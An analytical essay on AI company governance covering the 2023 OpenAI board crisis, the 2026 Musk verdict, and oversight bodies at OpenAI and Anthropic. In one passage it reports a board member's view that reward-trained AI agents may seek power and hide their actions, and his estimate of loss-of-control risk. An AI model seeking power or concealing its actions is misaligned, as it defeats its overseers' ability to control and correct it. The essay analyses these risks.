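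A fair test of a backlash is whether its leaders would accept an independent inquiry before demanding a result. The staff letter demanded Altman's return and the directors' resignations before any inquiry. This suited the people who wanted the crisis to end quickly, but it meant the investigation began after the old board had lost the dispute. The directors were in a poor position to object, since they had dismissed Altman without an inquiry of their own.

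### What a board can secure beforehand

Before a board dismisses a chief executive, it needs a successor who has agreed to take the job and to keep it under pressure. At OpenAI, Murati accepted the post but then worked to bring Altman back. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly declined the job the weekend after the dismissal. The directors also discussed giving it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

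The successor's most important task is to keep the senior people whom others would follow. Asking them in advance whether they would stay could reveal the plan. But a company can have a standing policy of paying key staff a bonus for staying six months after any change of chief executive. Like an emergency succession plan, this need not suggest distrust.

It could treat share sales in the same way. Buyers could commit to complete a sale at an agreed minimum price even if the leadership changed. They would probably pay less in return, which employees might dislike. But a guaranteed sale would have removed one of the strongest financial reasons to demand Altman's return. In the table's terms, it would also have made a break-up less likely, so more doubters could have refused to sign.

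A board could seek a supplier contract that guarantees computing power for a year after any change of leadership. It could also use a second supplier, so that no single supplier could stop the company's work. Microsoft's job offer would have been harder to prevent. A promise not to hire a partner's staff limits where people can work, and American competition law restricts such agreements. The board might instead have asked Microsoft for a short notice period before any mass hiring, to give both sides time to talk.

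A supplier has little reason to accept such terms once it knows that the company depends on it, so the best time to ask for them is before the company takes the supplier's money. Anthropic's trustees should care about this too, since Google and Amazon have both invested heavily in Anthropic.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares if their company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board under commercial pressure might set easy goals. The chapter therefore suggests that an outside body, such as one modelled on Anthropic's trust, judge the company's safety instead. Share awards usually pay out after about three years, but some dangers could take much longer to appear.

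Another proposal is to pay staff and suppliers more in cash, so fewer become superstakeholders. The company could raise the money with bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or with cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. That conversion would reduce existing shareholders' stakes, which gives them a reason to defend the mission. According to the chapter, private startups probably could not find enough buyers, because they cannot sell to the general public. Anthropic has been able to sell to the public since its shares began trading in November 2026, but it would still have to persuade buyers to accept a lower return for the sake of safety.

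## The lasting costs to directors, companies and safety advocates

OpenAI's directors had arranged almost none of these protections when they intervened against the company's leadership in November 2023, and their intervention failed. People have since blamed it for weakening the safety work it was supposed to protect, discrediting a movement and damaging careers.

Each of these harms could have come from the decision to dismiss Altman, his return, or the board's poor explanation. Some would have followed even a successful and well-explained dismissal. Others arose only because Altman came back. A fuller explanation would have prevented the rest, whether or not he returned. The causes overlap because the poor explanation also made his return more likely.

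### The directors and their witnesses

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats because the dismissal failed. If Altman had stayed away, they could have kept them.

Toner's career shows little sign of lasting harm. *Time* magazine listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, and by 2026 she was interim executive director of the Georgetown centre where she had worked since 2019. The board's silence hurt her more in the short term. On 21 November 2023, before the board had given any example of Altman's alleged dishonesty, newspapers reported that he and Toner had quarrelled over her research paper, so a personal grudge looked like a plausible motive. McCauley has said much less in public, and there is little evidence of how the episode affected her career.

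After the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sutskever never returned to his old role at the laboratory he had co-founded, and he announced his departure on 14 May 2024. But he started a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month, and by September it had raised $1 billion. Investors evidently did not consider his part in the attempt disqualifying.

Murati may have been harmed too, even though she had helped to bring Altman back. She left OpenAI in September 2024 to found a competitor. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, Josh Kushner of Thrive Capital later called her and said he was "concerned about" her "reputation" and that former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". A representative for Kushner said this account lacked context, and Altman said he had not known of the call. If the account is accurate, executives who give evidence to a board have reason to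 worry about the chief executive's allies as well as the chief executive.

### Altman and OpenAI

The dismissal did not immediately harm Altman's public standing. On 6 December 2023, nineteen days after the board fired him, *Time* named him its CEO of the Year.

The vague accusation was still unfair to Altman, because he could not refute it without knowing which statements it referred to. In January 2025 he wrote that he and his colleagues had been unable to get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. He called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #10*.

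The serious damage to Altman's reputation came later, in court. Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The board's dismissal of Altman contributed to the damage because Musk's lawyers used it as evidence of his dishonesty. But if the witnesses were right, Altman's own conduct was the underlying cause, and the board should not be blamed.

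OpenAI itself recovered quickly. Its valuation rose from about $80 billion in February 2024 to $852 billion by the time of the trial. Part of that increase was new money from investors, and no one can tell from these figures how the company would have done without the crisis, but lasting financial damage seems unlikely. The crisis may still hurt OpenAI when it sells shares to the public. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that the worst evidence about the company's governance was now permanently on the public record and that large investors would use it to judge Altman's credibility.

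### Effective altruism and AI safety advocates

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think preventing an AI catastrophe should be a priority. Within days of the dismissal, commentators blamed the movement for it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI.

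This explanation fits at most two of the four votes. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement, and McCauley had been a trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo and Sutskever had no comparable ties, and Sutskever wrote the memo. The directors' complaint was that their chief executive had misinformed them, which would make sense to a director of any company. They could have said so in November 2023, and because they didn't, others supplied an ideological motive. Most of the harm to the movement therefore came from how badly the directors explained their decision.

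It is hard to measure how much the dismissal harmed effective altruism, because the movement was already in disrepute. Its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before the dismissal. In March 2024 the press reported that some staff at the US standards agency objected to Paul Christiano's expected appointment to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano is a safety researcher with links to the movement, and the government still appointed him in April.

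Surveys by the Pew Research Center do not show a fall in public concern about AI. In August 2023, 52% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about it, and a year later 51% did. Pew did not ask about safety advocates, so these surveys cannot show whether the advocates lost public respect. Legislators kept listening to them. California's legislature passed a safety bill in August 2024, which the governor vetoed, and the state enacted SB 53 in 2025. The advocates seem to have lost the most respect among technology investors and founders, many of whom had already opposed them.

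### Whether the attempt set safety back at OpenAI

The more serious charge is that the directors damaged safety work inside the company. If true, this would support Fried and Reiter's claim that mission guardians can defeat their own mission.

OpenAI's safety staff lost two teams and their leaders over the following year. In July 2023 the company had set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and given it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever announcing he was leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week, after ten months. In October 2024 Miles Brundage also left, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised the company on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for AGI.

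One explanation is that the failed dismissal removed the people who could have protected this work. Four of the six directors had been willing to dismiss the chief executive for misinforming them, but of those four, only D'Angelo was still on the board by March 2024. Superalignment had also lost its most powerful sponsor, since Sutskever was no longer a director and was barely present at the company. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi argues that the firing, the way people framed it and Altman's increased power probably caused much of what followed. He thinks Altman now effectively controls OpenAI and that the board's right to fire him means very little in practice.

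The other explanation is commercial pressure, which existed well before November 2023. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest computers with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. If Murati was right, the team would not have received the promised computing power under any board.

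Safety researchers had also left OpenAI before its board tried to dismiss anyone. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 after disputes with Altman. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November, both without a boardroom crisis. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argues that the industry would demand scale and speed whoever was in charge.

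Leike's public statement on leaving supports both explanations. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, so by his account the decline began before the dismissal. But he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, so conditions may have worsened afterward.

Commercial pressure explains OpenAI's direction better than the failed dismissal does, though the dismissal better explains when Sutskever left and why the board lost directors who might have resisted. It explains less about the end of AGI Readiness, which lasted another eleven months and whose leader said he wanted more freedom to publish. If the attempt did set safety back, it was mainly because it failed, since success would have left Sutskever and his allies in control.

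These costs should also be compared with what would have happened otherwise, since the board might not have remained secure and committed to safety. The directors' majority was fragile, and Altman had already discussed removing Toner. If the directors had done nothing, they might have lost their influence more slowly, and the public would have learned much less about why.

The new board's priorities are a further cost, though the crisis only partly explains them. The settlement that ended the crisis chose the first new directors, but the restructuring of October 2025 gave outside investors ordinary shares and a stronger claim to returns. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control. Olson wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026) that the new directors were pressing OpenAI harder for returns and that another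 dramatic dismissal was unlikely. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. OpenAI also made a public promise to its Superalignment team, so the time and computing power it gives to safety work are a better test than Altman's statement.

### The exit agreements

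For six months after Altman's return, most people outside OpenAI heard only that the old board had acted rashly. That began to change in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than all their other savings.

Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI released former employees from the promise within days.

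The dispute changed opinions because employees could check this accusation against their own contracts, which they could not do with anything the board had said about Altman in 2023. It also showed that the agreements gave former staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so their lack of public criticism had never been good evidence that they were satisfied. Toner gave her podcast interview later the same month, to an audience that had just seen a document contradict what Altman had said.

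In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to support part of Musk's case against OpenAI. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew about the agreements. The accusation of lying is an inference from the signed documents, and Altman denies having known, but it came from someone who had worked for him and had not been on the old board.

### The New Yorker investigation

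Farrow and Marantz published their investigation on 6 April 2026. They compared Sutskever's memos with Amodei's private notes. Sutskever and Amodei had never been close, but they had reached similar conclusions about Altman. Semafor reported that some of the former directors had read the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with humanity's future.

Altman's critics took the article as confirmation of their views. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asked whether anyone would want Altman alone to decide on releasing a model that could enable a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and called for outside review of his decisions. thezvi, a long-standing critic of Altman, thought the article mostly fair but said it tended to make ordinary facts look suspicious. The article also relied on many anonymous sources, some of whom had reasons to dislike Altman.

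Early on 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. In a blog post about the attack that day, he also replied to the New Yorker article, calling it "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. NonZero Newsletter noted that he suggested a connection between the article and the attack by reflecting on "the power of words and narratives". The attack was a crime against his family, but it has no bearing on whether the reporting was accurate.

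Altman also apologised in the post, writing that he had made many mistakes and was not proud of his fear of conflict or of how he had behaved in confrontations with the previous board, according to Kotova. This went further than his earlier remark about a failure by well-meaning people because he acknowledged his own behaviour towards the directors, but he did not concede that he had deceived them. A person who avoids conflict may well tell different people what each wants to hear, which his colleagues could experience as lying even if he never planned to deceive anyone.

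### What the May 2026 verdict decided

Musk's lawsuit could have settled some of these questions but did not. The jury considered his claims that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a commercial business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and order up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

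On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims came too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had assisted the alleged breach, which the jurors had not reached. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

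The verdict therefore left open whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and whether Altman was honest. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had told the jurors that Altman's credibility was directly at issue and that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe him. He was wrong, because a juror who thought Altman a habitual liar could still decide that Musk had missed the deadline. Whether he had missed it depended on what he knew more than three years before he sued in 2024, long before the board dismissed Altman.

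The trial also could not settle whether OpenAI was safe. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

Musk said the court had relied on a "calendar technicality" and that he would appeal. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. Even a successful appeal would first reopen the question of timing.

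The testimony matters more than the verdict for judging the old board. When asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and said, "Not always." Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Taylor said Altman had been forthright with the new board about his conflicts of interest. These accounts can all be true, because Altman could have been honest with some colleagues and not with others.

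### Whether the directors were right after all

By the end of the trial, the directors' concern looked better founded than it had in November 2023. But much of the evidence came from the same four people, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, repeating under oath what they had said or written before. Their testimony adds some weight because false statements are riskier under oath, but it doesn't independently corroborate their earlier accounts. The exit agreements and Amodei's notes add more weight because they did not come from Sutskever's memo or the board.

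Being right about Altman would not make the directors right to dismiss him when and how they did. Take again the invented example of a board that can act at once or spend two months preparing, with a 0.3 risk of a leak. If the directors become surer that their concern is sound, the expected values change as follows:

| Probability that the concern is sound | Acting at once | Preparing first |
|---|---|---|
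| 0.6 | −3 | 11.2 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 24.4 |

With stronger evidence, acting at once is slightly better than doing nothing, but preparing first is better still. The later testimony therefore rebuts the criticism that the directors had no good reason to intervene, but not the criticism that they should have investigated first, found a successor who would stay and prepared an explanation.

A fair judgment of the decision must also be based on what the directors could have known at the time. They could not have read Amodei's notes in the New Yorker or heard Murati's sworn answer, but they could have checked more of what Sutskever had told them.

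### Whether other boards will be deterred

Directors who consider dismissing a famous chief executive now know that OpenAI's board tried it and failed. The deterrent effect is very hard to measure because nobody can count the boards that had similar doubts and kept quiet. The personal consequences were milder than the drama suggests, since Toner and Sutskever both went on to prominent positions. Directors are more likely to be deterred by the prospect of failing and leaving the chief executive stronger.

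Despite that example, the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, publicly ruled out the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he left on 12 November 2026. He had left after revelations about extramarital relationships, one of them with a woman whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The company's shares fell sharply, and President Trump repeatedly backed Huang. On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). The shares then jumped 31%.

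This dispute was about personal conduct and national security rather than AI safety, but it shows that a board can lose such a dispute even at an ordinary company with no mission guardians, and that a president can side with employees and investors against the board. The chief executive's supporters may also have learned more from the 2023 events at OpenAI than directors did. Constantin (2026), in *‘Heroes have flaws’*, reports that the journalist Reed Albergotti told Altman a letter backing Huang looked copied from the one OpenAI's staff had signed. Altman said he felt strong empathy for Huang but did not know enough to say whether Huang should return.

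Nvidia's directors lost less than OpenAI's had. Harvey Jones remained chair, and Nvidia said that a committee of independent directors would finish its investigation of the foreign intelligence effort against Huang. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of directors. However, before the investigation was over, the board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour. If the investigating committee finds that he misled the board, the directors will have to decide whether to dismiss him a second time.

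## Powers short of dismissal: halting a release and choosing directors

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then had to take him back. A board that only delays a product does not have to find a new chief executive, and its staff have no dismissed leader to support. The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic have narrower powers short of dismissal, though the two companies have divided them very differently.

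### Which powers are easiest to use

| Power | How easily the body can undo it | Evidence needed | Information needed | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring more tests or safeguards | At once | A specific unanswered question about the model | Test results and planned safeguards | Complaints about delay |
| Halting a release | Quickly, though rivals may win customers meanwhile | A documented danger or a skipped review | The same, before the release date | Pressure from managers and investors that grows each week |
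| Replacing directors | Partly, since their votes stand | Signs that the board is supervising managers badly | What directors asked, learned and decided | Little from most staff, but possibly lawsuits or a fight over the rules |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Only by taking them back | Several independent witnesses and the chief executive's answer | How the chief executive behaves, and who would stay afterwards | Threats to leave by staff, investors and partners |

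Halting a release is the easiest of the stronger powers to use credibly. The oversight body can justify the halt by pointing to unfinished tests, and it need not accuse anyone of lying. Other experts can check the results, and the company can release the model once it has fixed the problem. If the body was wrong, the company has lost some sales and time.

A long halt is harder to defend, especially if competitors don't stop. In the earlier invented example, a delay that cost 10 units and prevented half of a 1,000-unit loss was worthwhile if the concern had more than a 2% chance of being right. If a rival is about to release a similar model, and the delay would therefore prevent only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%. A halt long enough to cost 60 units would then be unjustified even if the concern were certain to be right, because it could save only 50.

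Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to rush into any profitable work that a guarded company gives up. They also cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was as good or better. Halting a release therefore works best against a danger specific to one company's model, such as a missing safeguard, and worst against a danger that every leading company is creating at once.

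Replacing directors is slower than halting a release. New directors need time to learn about the company, so this power cannot stop a model due out within days. It suits a body that thinks the board has stopped asking hard questions, and it requires less proof about any single incident. But it is easier to misuse, because nobody can test a claim that a director lacks judgment the way they can test a model.

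Neither power works well against a chief executive who hides information. A committee cannot halt a release it has not heard about, and new directors would depend on the same chief executive for information as the old ones did.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general set conditions for the state not to oppose the restructuring, including the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release and the Foundation's power over the commercial company's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation can also veto changes to the company's stated public benefit and certain major transactions, such as a merger.

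The company's certificate of incorporation goes further by requiring directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, when they decide on safety and security. For other decisions, they have the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors to balance several interests. The safety and security rule answers part of the objection that Not For Private Gain raised before the change, although the mission is as open-ended as it was in 2023.

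Others at OpenAI consider a release before the SSC does. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough, and the SSC can intervene.

A release therefore goes ahead unless the committee halts it, so what the committee knows, and when, matters as much as its authority. If the SSC learned of the Safety Advisory Group's advice only through Altman, it could be as poorly informed as the old board was about the GPT-4 approvals. The committee needs to receive the group's recommendations directly and early enough to question them.

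### Two boards with mostly the same members

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so if they lost confidence in that board, they would have to remove themselves. They could still remove one or two colleagues, and future directors might belong to only one board.

The overlap also affects the directors' incentives. The Foundation owns a stake in the company, so its directors have more money to give away when the company makes more. Fried and Reiter think this will make them less willing to sacrifice profit. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thought the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

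Two of the Foundation's directors do not sit on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the SSC. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose government appointment had drawn objections in 2024, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Both men can therefore vote to halt a release without having to answer for the company's sales.

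OpenAI's investors can remove up to a third of the company's directors within twelve months if holders of two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation does not own agree, according to Fried and Reiter. The Foundation could presumably appoint similar people in their place, so removing directors would mostly embarrass the board or slow it down.

Fried told Fortune (2026) that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He did not expect them to do anything drastic soon, because the people have changed, but he thought a structure should also work under future directors. Other critics worry that the directors will do too little, and point out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried considered that change less important than it looked. He is right that the directors have the power to act,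 but the overlap and the Foundation's stake make them more likely, at least for now, to use it too little than too much.

### Why Christiano joined

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

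Christiano gave two reasons for the urgency. First, AI may soon take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that its systems might be able to do this within 18 months, and he thought it could take from several months to several years. These systems would then build better ones, possibly fast enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Second, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical.

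Christiano joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He hoped to contribute expertise and said the other committee members, the board and the leadership were taking the problem seriously. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

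His appointment makes the SSC better able to question OpenAI's researchers, which most members of the old board lacked the skill to do. He also listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps a company can take by itself. But he didn't explain what evidence would lead him to vote for a halt, and he has one vote on the committee. He has some influence beyond that vote, because people outside the company would notice if he resigned in protest.

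### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has a narrower role than the OpenAI Foundation because it chooses only a majority of the directors. Anthropic divides votes among five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

| Holder | Class | Voting power |
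|---|---|---|
| The LTBT | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders | F | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | A | The remaining 49.9% of general votes |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | No votes except where the law requires them |

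Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% share by issuing more shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

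After the founders' share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that this makes hostile takeovers harder. Ordinary shareholders would also need longer to change the board.

Anthropic chose the founding trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the serving trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

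The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed the prospectus in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

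That description of the four is fair, but it may matter less at Anthropic than it would on OpenAI's SSC, because the trustees do not review models for release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and, as Anthropic wrote when Bernanke joined, advise the board and leadership on critical decisions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), based on a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Fried and Reiter found no such veto, so the trustees would probably have to stop a decision through the directors.

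The board has a safety and risk committee of two: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It is uncertain whether they make the final decision on a dangerous model. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. OpenAI's rules are clearer because they name a committee and give it the power to halt a release.

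### Could the trust dismiss Dario Amodei?

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but four of the seven directors could. The trust elects four directors, who together appear to have enough votes to dismiss him.

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the trust's hold on the board was smaller in practice because one of its four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the company's certificate, the trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. A three-to-three vote would not have removed anyone. The certificate let the chief executive break ties unless he had a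 conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job.

It was unclear even which directors the trust had elected. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei among the trust's choices in April and Liddell among the shareholders', but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had elected Liddell. If people who study the company's documents cannot easily tell which directors answer to the trust, staff and investors will also find it hard to judge how independent the board is.

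Even with the vacancy filled, the trust would face a check on one of its four directors, the "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally expects nominating committee members to be independent, but it exempts companies whose boards are controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board.

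This gives employees a say when the board is evenly split. Suppose the trustees want to replace the chief executive, and the founders' three directors oppose them. The trustees can fill three seats on their own, so the designated director would have the deciding vote, and employees could stop the trustees from designating someone else. Anthropic's staff could therefore block a new majority by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had no formal role in 2023 and had to threaten to leave.

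A ballot is better than a petition in some ways. Employees could reject the trust's choice without having to threaten the company's survival, and if the ballot were secret, they could vote against their colleagues' wishes without being identified. But most employees would probably own shares that could lose value if Amodei left, so the check gives a formal vote to people with the conflict of interest that the trust was meant to avoid.

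Amodei would also keep some of his power if he were dismissed. He would still belong to the founders' company, which elects three directors, so he could stay on the board if most of the founders supported him. OpenAI's directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board on the same day. The trust's directors could not remove Anthropic's founders this way, and would have to work with them afterwards.

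Money would be a smaller problem at first. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so investors could not quickly leave it short of cash by withholding funding. But its commitments to buy computing power totaled roughly $800 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long halt to a profitable model could therefore put some of that funding at risk, even if Google did not object to the halt. Amazon, another supplier and investor, has agreed to limit its stake to 12%.

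### Can investors still remove the trustees?

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could override the trust by amending it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's legal advisers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this power as "a kind of failsafe". The trustees and the stockholders could also amend the trust together.

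Fried and Reiter think the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", makes the trustees more careful, because they could lose their positions if they pushed the mission much further than investors would accept. They doubt that investors would use it while humanity was really in danger, since investors would share the danger and might fear public criticism or government action.

This assumes that investors can recognise the danger. A chief scientist might think a model could help someone make a virus, while an investor looking at the same tests thinks the risk is exaggerated. If a trustee intervened, believing this was the emergency the trust exists for, the investor would think the trustee was overreaching. The switch is most likely to matter in honest disagreements like this.

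It is uncertain whether the switch survived the November listing. loops found no provision in the September 2026 certificate that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. In the prospectus, Anthropic did plan for the possibility of the trust's special share one day disappearing, and said it wanted "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

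Another restriction on the trust's directors was removed from the certificate. Under an earlier version, certain decisions could require approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's four could not have made such decisions alone. According to loops, the September version lacked this provision, though a private agreement with investors might still give their director some powers.

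If the failsafe survived, the founders' new share may have changed who can use it. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes. If the trust agreement counts those votes, the public cannot reach any majority without the founders. If it counts shares by economic value instead, the founders have much less influence. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company, so other investors could reach any threshold below about 90%.

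Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the chief executive and president would be among the people with the most influence over the trust's future, though its directors are supposed to supervise them. Investors eager for quick profits would have less chance to remove the trustees than Fried and Reiter described in May, but the trustees would have more reason to avoid a quarrel with the founders. Publishing the current trust agreement, including the exact votes needed to amend it, would show which reading is right.

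### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Founders often control technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, usually so that founders could keep most of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI.

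A board at any of these companies can delay a model's release, question managers and legally dismiss the chief executive. But the founders can vote out directors who displease them. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder is also the chief executive, so directors who wanted to stop him would need his votes to keep their seats. They might still persuade him, or resign and publicly explain why.

Anthropic's founders cannot vote out the trust's four directors, and OpenAI's investors cannot replace the Foundation's board. These bodies' powers may be imperfect, but nothing inside Google, Meta or SpaceX gives comparable protection to a safety decision that the controlling founders reject. Outsiders such as courts and regulators matter more at those companies.

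### Powers that outsiders rarely see in use

The trust has used its power to choose directors, most recently when it appointed Narasimhan in April 2026. There is no sign that Anthropic's leaders opposed the appointment, so it was not an intervention. It shows that the procedure works when everyone agrees, which is much easier than appointing a director over the leaders' objections.

The hopeful view of a quiet safety committee is that it can influence managers without using its power. If managers know the SSC can halt a release, they have a reason to finish the tests before they ask for approval. Fried and Reiter reason similarly about investors' power over Anthropic's trustees, which they think deters bad behaviour even if investors never use it.

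A sceptic would say that nobody knows whether such a power will work until a body uses it against determined managers. OpenAI's old board had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but most people learned how weak that right was only when the board used it. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies need not publish much about it.

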